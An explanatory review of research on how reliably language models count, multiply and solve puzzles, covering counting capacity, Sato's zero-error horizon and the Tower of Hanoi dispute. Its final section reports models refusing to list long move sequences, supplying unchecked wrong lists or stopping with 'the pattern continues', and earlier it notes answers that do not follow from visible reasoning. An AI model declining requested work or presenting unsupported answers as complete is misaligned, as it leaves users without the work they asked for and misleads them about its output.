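The request is for a single whole number with no explanation. The models have no tools in the main measurements, so they can't count by running a program.

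### From a tolerant search to an exact one

The first version looked for the limit with an adaptive search:

1. Start with a target length L of 32.
2. Draw 16 lengths at random within 20% of L. For 32, that means 26 to 38.
3. Ask the model to count a list of each length.
4. Average the 16 errors and divide by L. The model passes if the result is below 5%.
5. After a pass, double L. After a failure, try a length between the longest pass and the shortest failure, and keep narrowing the gap.

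A model that passes on lists of 64 letters and fails on lists of 128 would next be tested on about 96, then on about 112 if it passes or 80 if it fails.

Because the lengths are random, a model is very unlikely to pass with one fixed guess. If it always answered 128 when L is 128, it would be wrong by about 10% on average. Dai and Fan put the chance of passing a tier this way at about 0.025%. But a model can pass without getting any list right. At L = 64 the average error can be as high as 3.2, so a model whose every answer was three too low would pass. At L = 2,000 it could be wrong by almost 100 each time. A single very wrong answer can also make an otherwise accurate model fail. If a model says 1,000 for a list of 400 and gets the other 15 lists right, its average error is 37.5, over the limit of 20.

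The current version gives no credit for near misses. It asks for a count once at each length, from 1 upward, and marks each reply right or wrong. It then looks for the cut that best divides the record into a stretch where the model is mostly right and a stretch where it is mostly wrong. For a cut after length k in a record of n lengths, the fit is

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

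Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of correct answers below and above the cut, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding accuracies. The counting capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below one half.

Suppose a model gets 58 of the first 60 lengths right, with its first mistake at 23, and then only 4 of the next 40. If the cut were just before the first mistake, the model would be right on 40 of the 78 lengths above it. That is more than half, so the rule forbids that cut. A cut at 60 gives 97% accuracy up to the cut and 10% above it. Isolated mistakes like the one at 23 are normal. In 284 of 296 measurements, Dai and Fan found right answers at lengths above the first wrong one.

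The table gives capacities under both measures. "Off" and "on" refer to reasoning, where they measured a model both ways.

| Model | Earlier measure | Current measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 off, 627 on |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618 off, 622 on |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 352 | 518 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 317 |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 226 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 off, 174 on |
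| Claude Opus 5 | – | 179 off, 132 on |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 94 off, 96 on |
| Kimi K3 | – | 54 off, 51 on |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 36 off, at least 72 on |

Most capacities were lower under the exact rule, and Claude Opus 4's fell by almost three quarters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's capacity rose, perhaps because a few wildly wrong answers had previously made it fail a tier early.

Newer models are not always better. The capacity of Anthropic's Opus models stayed near 600 from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, then dropped to about 157 with Opus 4.7. Across all developers, the median capacity was 27 for models released in 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Over the same period, the median context window, the amount of text a model can accept at once, grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. A list of 317 letters takes up only about 600 tokens.

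These figures are less precise than their published margins suggest. The margin for Gemini 3.7 Flash is 350 to 373, but when Dai and Fan repeated the measurement five times for a later experiment, they got 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394. The margin covers only the uncertainty in locating the cutoff from one set of results, not the variation between repeated measurements.

### What the wrong answers look like

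In the first version, models counted correctly up to some length and then abruptly began giving round numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far off. Across all models, the most common wrong answer was 500. Dai and Fan took this as a sign that a model has a finite supply of internal states for counting, like fingers, and guesses once it has used them up.

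In the repeated measurements, accuracy fell steeply but not all at once, from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 lengths, or about a tenth of the capacity.

Not all the wrong answers are guesses. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went wrong beyond its limit, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases, so it might answer 197 for a list of 297. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tries, at lengths up to 479. A model that had lost count altogether could not do this, so it seems to have skipped a block of a hundred and counted the rest correctly. It also made this error when it had to write the number in words, so the error doesn't come from writing out the digits.

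In the current version, 8.6% of 45,287 replies broke the instruction to give a single number, mostly when the count was beyond the model's capacity. More than half of these replies were blank, usually because the model had used up its output limit.

### Changing the symbol

Dai and Fan tried eleven combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 370 with "a" and commas and 428 with "aa", but only 96 with the Greek letter α. It reached 42 when a section sign (§) replaced the comma between the letters. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored almost the same with either separator, reaching 351 with commas and 349 with section signs.

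Capacity still depends far more on the model than on the symbol. Differences between models account for 77% of the variation in capacity on a logarithmic scale, while the symbol and separator account for 6%. The rest comes from chance and effects specific to individual models. The number of tokens per letter explains only about 1% of the variation within each of these models. However, in a separate group of six downloadable models, replacing commas with spaces halved the number of tokens and lowered every model's capacity. The design therefore reduces tokenization effects but does not eliminate them.

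A general-purpose counter would work equally well for any symbol. The drop from 370 to 42 suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no such counter, at least none that it applies to every list.

### Switching reasoning on

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking that the setting changed how much each model wrote. With reasoning on, models wrote a median of 224 times as many tokens. The median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning lets a model write down its running total, and the middle half of the models changed by between −3 and +7 letters. Several DeepSeek models gained much more, with capacities of 10 to 15 letters without reasoning and 70 or more with it.

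Sixteen of the 77 models reached their output limit before they clearly failed to count. Raising that limit fourfold, to 32,768 tokens, moved the median gain only from 0 to 1 letter.

Turning reasoning off did not always stop a model from writing out its count. In a separate test with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 400 of 460 replies, against the instructions. A limit of 128 tokens cut those counts short, and the model's measured capacity was only 39 to 65. Its capacity of 320 with a normal limit therefore includes much visible counting, so for this model, comparing reasoning on with reasoning off means comparing two ways of writing out the count.

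The models' written reasoning shows why reasoning helps so little. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the number returned did not follow from the visible work. In others, the model listed the letters one by one but stopped at a round total or continued past the end of the list. In one trace, the model reached 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." Some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the visible text may leave out work that the model did.

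A model can easily write "198, 199, 200", but nothing in a list of repeated "a"s marks the 200th one, so the model can't check which letter it has reached. If it were counting the words in a paragraph, it could copy each word next to its number and find its place again.

### The signal inside Gemma 3 27B

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Dai and Fan examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The model first miscounted at 27 letters and soon settled on answers such as 60 and, for longer lists of letters, 100.

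They began with lists that the model had counted correctly. In each of the four layers they examined, they found a weighted sum of the activations at the last token before the answer that matched the true count. This sum rose linearly as the list grew, but the pattern disappeared at the length where the answers went wrong. The margin by which the model scored the correct number above the alternatives also shrank at that length, so the errors were not only due to random sampling of tokens.

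A readable signal might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, Dai and Fan gave the model 10 letters and replaced some of its activations with those from a list of a different length, between 1 and 26. Replacing the last token's activations changed the answer only in late layers, around layer 51. Replacing the letters' activations, with the new ones stretched or squeezed to fit the 10 positions, had a stronger effect and worked in the middle layers, around layer 31. The model apparently builds up a count across the letters in its middle layers and moves it to the last token in later layers.

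They also tried to correct failed counts by setting the signal to the value it should have had. This did not reliably produce the right answer across 40 trials, so the answer must depend on more than this signal.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemma 3 27B has thousands of activations at each layer and got only 26 lengths right before its first mistake. With that many activations, some weighted sum will match 26 values perfectly whether or not it means anything. Dai and Fan give the same warning in the current version, where they test each signal on lengths left out of the fit. In six other downloadable models, the signals predicted these lengths well. Past the capacity, the signal in the earliest layer examined kept rising in all six models but more slowly than the true count, so the early layers still carried rough information about length but not the exact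 number. In the last layer, the signal turned downward.

Another swap gives more direct evidence of a running count. Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last eight letters in one list with those from another list, then added more letters. If a list of 12 received activations from a list of 20 and then four more letters, a model that continued from the transplanted count would answer 24 instead of 16. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the number predicted by the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases.

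Other experiments point to a different failure, which a shortage of internal states can't explain, in which the model represents the correct count internally but outputs a wrong one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied models that miscount as few as ten repeated words. In Llama 3.2, the correct count could be read from the same layer where the wrong answer formed, and one component in that layer produced the same wrong answer whatever the length. In some models, replacing spaces with commas corrected the output. *RepProbe* (2026) found a similar gap in models that count repeated actions in videos, and the models' answers often defaulted to the same few numbers.

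### Counting capacity and other benchmarks

The first version compared counting capacity with scores on science questions (GPQA Diamond), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and puzzles about rules that transform coloured grids (ARC-AGI-2). The correlations were weak to moderate, and Dai and Fan concluded that standard benchmarks largely don't measure this kind of reliability. The exception was ARC-AGI-2, where the scores of models released after the benchmark rose almost linearly with the logarithm of counting capacity. They argued that these models had become familiar with the puzzle format, and that the same internal limit that restricted their counting now restricted their scores.

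Later releases don't fit that argument well. Across three successive Claude Opus models, counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 while the ARC-AGI-2 score rose. Capacity also fell from 73 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 54 in Kimi K3, while the ARC-AGI-2 score more than quadrupled.

The current version uses rank correlation to compare counting capacity with 66 benchmarks. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmarks, is 0.66 across 103 models. The correlation with a model's total number of parameters (the values set by training) is 0.69. Counting capacity is therefore partly a rough measure of size and general ability.

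One relationship goes beyond that, between counting capacity and the time horizon, which is the research organisation METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The correlation is 0.78, and 0.74 after Dai and Fan allow for general ability. But only 24 models have all three scores, and adding counting capacity to a prediction of the time horizon improves the prediction by an amount that could be chance. Within the Claude Opus line, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes over four releases while counting capacity stayed near 600, so models can get much better at long tasks without getting better at counting.

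### Does the failure extend to following rules?

In the first version, Dai and Fan wrote that all models are "incapable of stably executing simple learned rules". In the second, they added that reliable AI agents would need fundamentally new architectures. Both claims rest on a test in which models may not use tools and must answer with only a number.

The ban on tools matters a great deal because a one-line program can count a list of any length. The second version states that failures persist even with an external tool, but in the experiment behind this statement, the models only simulated writing the list to a file by copying it into their replies. The current version has two models copy the list into a real tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 letters exactly and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448, although their counting capacities are 352 and 89. On longer lists, one model dropped whole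 blocks and the other repeated material, so a counting tool would receive the wrong list if the model had to retype it. Dai and Fan point out that the problem disappears if the tool reads the stored text directly.

Having to answer with a single number explains less of the failure, since most models do no better with reasoning on, when they can work through the count before answering. But a model can't cross letters off as it counts, as a person with a pencil would to keep track of 300 of them. A person counting them by eye, without pointing or marking, could easily lose track too.

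The strongest evidence against the broad claim comes from control experiments in the current version. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89, but it followed chains of about 299 links in which each word pointed to the next. It also added and subtracted 320 numbers in order without a mistake. Both tasks apply a simple rule hundreds of times, but every step has its own words or numbers, so the model can keep track of its position. When models tracked objects that swapped locations, reasoning multiplied the number of swaps they could follow by a median of 4.6, but their counting capacity by only 1.07.

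The first version also argued that counting and problem-solving compete for the same internal resource, because one model counted less accurately while it answered reasoning and coding questions. In a later experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity seemed to drop to 64% of normal when it also had to apply a rule to a row of digits, but the average over five repeats was 108%. A few combinations of tasks did lower capacity, most clearly when Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of words while counting. Some tasks therefore do interfere with counting, but less than the first results suggested.

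Dai and Fan now limit their claim to running totals that a model can't tie to a particular place in the text. Most of what an agent handles, such as lines of code and file names, differs from one item to the next. The risk is greatest when an agent has to retype several hundred identical entries, because it can pass on the wrong number of them without any sign of an error.

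## Testing every instance from the smallest upward

Dai and Fan's counting capacity allows for isolated mistakes, so a model that first miscounts at 23 letters can still have a capacity of 60. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposed a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest size up to which a model answers every instance correctly. The same model's zero-error horizon would be 22.

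Most tasks, unlike counting one repeated symbol, have many instances of each size. Sato's method tests all of them, so the result has no sampling error.

### Finding a horizon by hand

Sato first fixes the model, the task and the wording of the request. The model always picks its highest-scoring token, so it should give the same answer every time. Let B_n be the set of all instances of size n, T_n the set of all instances of size n or smaller, and C the set of instances that the model answers correctly. Then

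zero-error horizon = max{n : T_n ⊆ C}.

A limiter is an instance of the next size up that the model gets wrong. It proves that the horizon is no higher.

Parity makes a convenient example. The task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones (answer 0) or an odd number (answer 1). For the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the test runs like this:

1. Length 1 has two strings, 0 and 1. The model gets both right.
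2. Length 2 has four: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the model gets them all right. It has now passed 6 instances.
3. Length 3 has eight strings, from 000 to 111. The model passes them all, for a total of 14.
4. Length 4 has sixteen. The model passes them too, for a total of 30.
5. Length 5 has 32. In numerical order, the 25th is 11000. It contains two ones, so the answer is 0, but the model answers 1.

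The horizon is 4 and the limiter is 11000. The test stops at the first failure, so the horizon would be 4 whether GPT-5.2 failed one string of length 5 or all 32.

### GPT-5.2 on four tasks

Sato tested GPT-5.2 on three other tasks in the same way. In multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of its two numbers. In the parentheses task, the model must say whether every opening parenthesis in a string has a matching closing one. In graph colouring, it must find the fewest colours needed to give every two linked points different colours.

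| Task | Horizon | Instances covered | Limiter | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | 4 | 30 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced parentheses | 10 | 2,046 | five opening, then six closing | not balanced | balanced |
| Graph colouring | 4 | 75 | links 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

(The 75 graphs include relabelled copies of the same graph.)

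The graph in the last row needs only two colours, one for points 1 and 3 and another for points 2, 4 and 5. The parenthesis string cannot balance because it has an odd number of characters, 11.

An exhaustive test can also catch a model that scores well by always giving the same answer. In the parentheses task, only 64 of the 2,046 strings up to length 10 are balanced, so a model that always answered "not balanced" would be right 97% of the time. But its horizon would be 1, because it would fail on "()", which has length 2.

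For multiplication, the request was "Answer with only the integer", followed by a product such as "127*82=". Sato's published commands also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to 0. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", the default, so reasoning was off. The request also kept the model from showing its working in the answer. This is roughly like a person giving the first answer that comes to mind. OpenAI advises users who leave reasoning off to ask the model to outline its steps first, whereas Sato asked for the integer alone.

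Reasoning did not reliably fix the parentheses error. In January 2026, Sato used the web interface to give the same string to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The model often called the string balanced. Sato doesn't report the number of right and wrong answers, so the failure rate is unknown.

### Why horizons for different tasks don't compare

GPT-5.2 has a horizon of 126 for multiplication and 4 for parity. The multiplication horizon required 15,876 (126 × 126) right answers in a row and the parity horizon required 30, so the difference in horizons doesn't mean the model is thirty times better at multiplication.

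Suppose a model gets each instance right with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it gets 100 in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Those 100 right answers are enough for a horizon of 10 in multiplication but only 5 in parity, because there are 62 strings of lengths 1 to 5 and another 64 of length 6.

At 99.9% accuracy, the model has an even chance of passing about 693 instances in a row. Its typical horizon would be 26 in multiplication and 8 in parity, although it is equally reliable at both. To have an even chance of reaching GPT-5.2's horizons, a model needs an accuracy of about 97.7% in parity and about 99.996% in multiplication. Real errors are not independent, and larger instances are usually harder, so these figures only illustrate the effect of the number of instances.

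The horizon also depends on how the researcher defines size. If the size of a multiplication problem were the number of digits in the larger number, GPT-5.2 would have a horizon of 2 instead of 126, because it gets every product of two-digit numbers right but fails on one that includes a three-digit number. Horizons are therefore best for comparing models on a single task with a single definition of size.

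### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Sato made such a comparison for multiplication with Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models tested had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table gives each model's horizon and its accuracy on all 9,801 products of numbers from 1 to 99.

| Parameters | Horizon | Range over five wordings | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Errors of exactly 10, 20, … or 100 |
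|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 0 to 10 | 55.0% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 10 to 20 | 75.9% | 78% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 9 to 15 | 79.3% | 76% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 21 to 22 | 93.2% | 84% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 26 to 43 | 97.1% | 87% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 33 to 46 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 40 to 45 | 98.6% | 90% |

Models with higher accuracy usually have a higher horizon, but not always. The two largest models made almost the same number of errors (140 and 141), but one first failed at size 34 and the other at size 43. The 3-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the 1.5-billion-parameter model but had a lower horizon.

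The third column shows how much the wording matters. Sato tried four wordings besides the original, such as "Compute 34 x 29" and "What is the product of 34 and 29?", each with its own instruction to give only the number. The 14-billion model's horizon was 26 with the original wording and 43 with one of the others. The 32-billion model was clearly ahead with the original wording, but the 14-billion model beat it on two of the five wordings and had a slightly higher average (36.4 against 35.6).

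### Recalled products or a procedure

A model could answer 34 × 29 by recalling the product from its training data or by following something like long multiplication. Sato argues that Qwen2.5 moves from recall toward a procedure as it grows. A model that relies on recall should fail on products missing from its training data, and one such failure among the small products is enough to keep the horizon low. With a procedure, most failures should be on products that involve a lot of carrying, which tend to be larger. This would explain why the horizon barely moved between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models, even though accuracy rose from 76% to 93%, and why the horizon climbed steadily in the models above 7 billion.

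The models' errors on the limiters themselves seem to change in a similar way. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1, as if it were adding. The 1.5-billion model answered 42 for 1 × 21, which is the correct answer to 2 × 21. The 32-billion model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 20 too high and looks like a carrying error.

Three further analyses support Sato's account, though none of them settles it.

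Sato counted how often each product appears in C4, a large public collection of web text, and correlated the counts with whether the model was right. The rank correlation fell from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest, but much of this drop occurred because the largest model made fewer errors, which lowers the highest possible correlation. It made only 141 errors in 9,801 products, so its correlation couldn't exceed about 0.21, even if every error fell on the rarest products. The smallest model made 4,412 errors, so its maximum was about 0.86. As a share of the maximum, the correlation fell only from 31% to 18%. This suggests that larger models depend less on having seen a product before, but the decline is much smaller than in the raw correlations.

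The size of the errors is better evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers that missed by 10, 20 or another multiple of ten up to 100. These answers have the right last digit, as they would after a mistake in carrying. Their share rose from 58% to 90%. The increase doesn't prove that the models carry out long multiplication, because a model that worked out the last digit and estimated the rest would make many of the same errors. The smallest model's 58% is far above the 10% or so that random last digits would give, so even that model had apparently learned something about last digits.

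Finally, Sato fitted a statistical model to all the answers to test whether carrying hurts large models more. According to the fit, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 6.0 for products without a carry and 4.2 for products with one. Larger models do better on both, but carrying reduces their odds by a larger factor, as one would expect if they were following a procedure. Products with a carry also tend to be larger and may differ in other ways, which the published analysis doesn't account for because it includes only carrying and model size.

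The horizon is weaker evidence of a procedure than Sato suggests. A model that relied on recall would also do best on small numbers, since people write small products more often than large ones. The 72-billion model's errors cluster among the larger numbers. If its 141 errors were spread at random over the whole table, the chance of finding none in the first 1,764 products would be less than one in a hundred billion. The 1.5-billion model's errors cluster there too. It got nearly a quarter of all products wrong, but none of the first 400.

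### The cost of exhaustive testing

The number of instances grows quickly as the horizon rises. Checking multiplication up to 1,000 means testing a million products. Checking parity up to length 20 means testing about 2.1 million strings, and each extra character doubles the total.

Sato uses four shortcuts to reduce the cost:

- Give the model the whole line "28 × 43 = 1204" and check in one pass that each digit would have been its first choice. This is faster than having the model write the answer token by token. If its first choice was something harmless, such as the comma in "1,204", the program lets the model write out its own answer before marking it.
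- Test instances of several sizes together, so that the graphics processor is never short of work.
- Process the instruction once and reuse the result for every instance.
- Do the same for any other shared beginning, such as the "1 ×" in 1 × 1, 1 × 2 and 1 × 3.

Together, these shortcuts cut the time for the 3-billion-parameter model from 2.7 seconds to 0.2 on a single graphics card. They made the test slower for the smallest model because it fails on the first product, so there is no time to save. The first shortcut also requires the model's scores for text it did not generate, so it suits downloadable models like Qwen2.5 better than models available only as an online service.

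The shortcuts don't change how fast the number of instances grows, and Sato expects that a real solution will need mathematical or formal methods.

Sampling is much cheaper. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, drew 100 instances at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500, for four tasks that included parity and matching brackets. They tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with reasoning on. At each model size, the probability of a right answer p fell roughly exponentially with instance size n:

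p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the starting probability, p∞ is the level at which the curve flattens, and ν sets how slowly accuracy falls. When n reaches ν, the model has lost about 63% of the accuracy it will eventually lose. For adding a list of numbers, ν rose from about 26 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 364 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

A model can have a very large decay scale ν and a tiny zero-error horizon, because ν describes its usual performance while the horizon depends only on the smallest instance it gets wrong. Laber and colleagues use whole numbers from 0 to 100, so there are 10,201 possible lists of two numbers. A model that failed one in a thousand of these lists would almost certainly have a horizon below 2, even if it could usually add lists of several hundred numbers.

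### Sato's case for the measure

Accuracy depends on the range of problems a researcher chooses. Sato gives the example of someone who compresses a 72-billion-parameter model into a 7-billion-parameter one and tests both only on products up to 20 × 20, where their accuracy is almost equal. On products up to 99 × 99, the smaller model makes far more errors. The horizons, 22 for the smaller model and 42 for the larger, show this gap without requiring a choice of range, so a researcher can't hide it by choosing an easy one. The researcher still chooses the wording and the definition of size, and both can change the result.

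A horizon also comes with a counterexample that anyone can check. Sato published the commands for GPT-5.2's failures so that readers could run them. A single failed instance is easy to inspect for a marking error, which might go unnoticed in an average. Published limiters can end up in training data, though, so a fair retest has to search for the horizon again.

Sato's third claim is that the measure can't saturate. Accuracy stops at 100%, while a horizon can keep rising. But the two are closely related, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows for METR's time horizon. If a model fails each step with probability ε, the longest task that it completes with probability q has

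n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

steps. With q at 50%, an error rate of 1% gives 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% gives 693. The accuracy per step has risen only from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like saturation, while the horizon has grown tenfold. Both numbers describe the same improvement.

The zero-error horizon grows more slowly than the error rate falls, because the number of instances rises faster than their size. If errors are independent, a tenfold drop in the error rate would roughly triple the horizon for multiplication but add only about three characters to the horizon for parity. If a model never made mistakes on short strings, researchers would run out of money or time long before they found its parity horizon.

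### Instability, wording and calculators

One error can change a horizon drastically. If a model has a horizon of 100 and a slightly altered version fails a single problem of size 10, the altered version's horizon is 9. Sato considers this sensitivity an advantage for an alarm in safety-critical work, where one careless mistake can be fatal. It is a disadvantage for comparing models, since a single product may account for the difference between two horizons.

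A horizon measured with one wording may not hold for another. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has a horizon of 15 with the original wording, but it fails a product of size 13 with a different one. Sato recommends measuring with several wordings and using the lowest result, and warns that a model may still fail problems within that horizon. In ordinary use, a product might follow several pages of other text, and five wordings can't represent every such context.

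Sato gives several reasons to test multiplication without a calculator, while accepting that models could use one in practice and might then have an infinite horizon. One reason is to understand the model itself. A model with a calculator also has to decide when to use it, and may get small sums wrong by doing them unaided. It can also misuse the calculator's answer. Finally, systems without tools are simpler to maintain.

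This reply justifies testing models without calculators, but not forbidding them to show their working. Sato argues that multiplication comes up in the middle of longer problems, where one wrong product can spoil the final answer. But a model that is already writing out its reasoning could split 127 × 82 into 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254, then add the two. The horizons for GPT-5.2 don't cover that case. They apply most directly to quick answers with reasoning off, and they are a real warning there because the model has reasoning off by default.

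### Later models

Nobody appears to have published zero-error horizons for models newer than GPT-5.2. The closest thing to a retest is *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), which tested five language models from several developers on simple tasks with reasoning switched off. Each request explained the task and included three solved examples, and input sizes ranged from 8 to 128.

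Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if any model scored 90% or more at size 128, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect record scores 100%. For parity, where guessing is right half the time, a model had to be right at least 95% of the time. None of the five models solved parity or any of the four bracket tasks. At least one did solve the problem of deciding whether all, or any, of the digits in a string are ones, so string length alone can't explain the failures on parity.

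A failure at length 128 is little evidence of how a model does at length 5, and these models may have far higher parity horizons than GPT-5.2's. Testing could start with every string up to length 10, which would take only 2,046 requests per model.

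## Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over what the collapse showed

Sato's test stops at a model's first mistake, but the best-known experiment with problem generators continued until the models solved nothing. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size of each. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, cited its Tower of Hanoi results in *The Guardian* as evidence of a fundamental limitation. Other researchers soon replied that the experiment was flawed because some of the puzzles had no solution, some answers were too long to fit in the models' output, and the scoring didn't distinguish a wrong move from a refusal to write out thousands of moves.

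### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver first has to move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. Then the largest disk moves once, and the other n − 1 disks move back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and

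M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

Five disks therefore need 31 moves, 8 need 255, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. None of these moves takes much thought. Every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. With three disks on peg A, the solution is:

> 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C

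The other three puzzles were:

- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. They must swap sides by sliding or jumping, and can't move backwards. This takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
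- Blocks World: the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top block of any stack.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator played out each list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

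The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on large ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks.

The models also wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until near the size where accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most were far below their length limits. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues read this as a limit on how far extra reasoning can help.

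### Room for the answer

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later admitted that the paper was meant as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). Malek and colleagues still consider some of its criticisms legitimate, though they saw a similar decline in their own tasks.

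One criticism concerns length. By Lawsen's count, each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens in the required format.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the full list of moves for 13 disks or more. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12 from their results. But the collapse came at about 8 disks, where the list takes up only 4% of the limit. Lawsen's first version explained this by assuming that a model must rewrite the whole list after every move, which would exhaust the limit at 6 or 7 disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen dropped the assumption.

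Shojaee and colleagues also reply that the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10. A model that had only run out of room would have made correct moves until its answer broke off. Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When R1 always picked its highest-scoring token, it failed at 8 disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 8 disks in 18.2% of attempts and failed completely at 9.

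### River crossings with no solution

Under the rules, a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across. The original experiment included groups that large, and its main text gave the boat a capacity of three. Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, made the same objection as Lawsen. One reader replied that the appendix could be read as giving larger groups a larger boat. Chan agreed that this was a natural reading, though the original paper never gave another boat size.

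The later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* keeps only groups of up to five pairs. It attributes the change to puzzle dynamics and doesn't say that the larger instances were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

That failure is real, but comparing it with success on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi is misleading because, as Chan points out, Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, while River Crossing requires a search. Chan also found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used one of its familiar names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", so they may have been recalling a published solution.

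*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reran the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances and giving the model ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people, including in the three-pair case. When the boat held four, it reliably solved the puzzle for up to 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

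The 100-pair puzzle is much easier than it looks. Two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so these moves never break the safety rule. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to search for a solution. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the boat stays the same size.

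### Refusals to list the moves

When Chan reran Tower of Hanoi with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then added a wrong list of moves without working through them. The newer Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. Lawsen cites another rerun in which a model stopped its list of moves early and wrote that the pattern continues.

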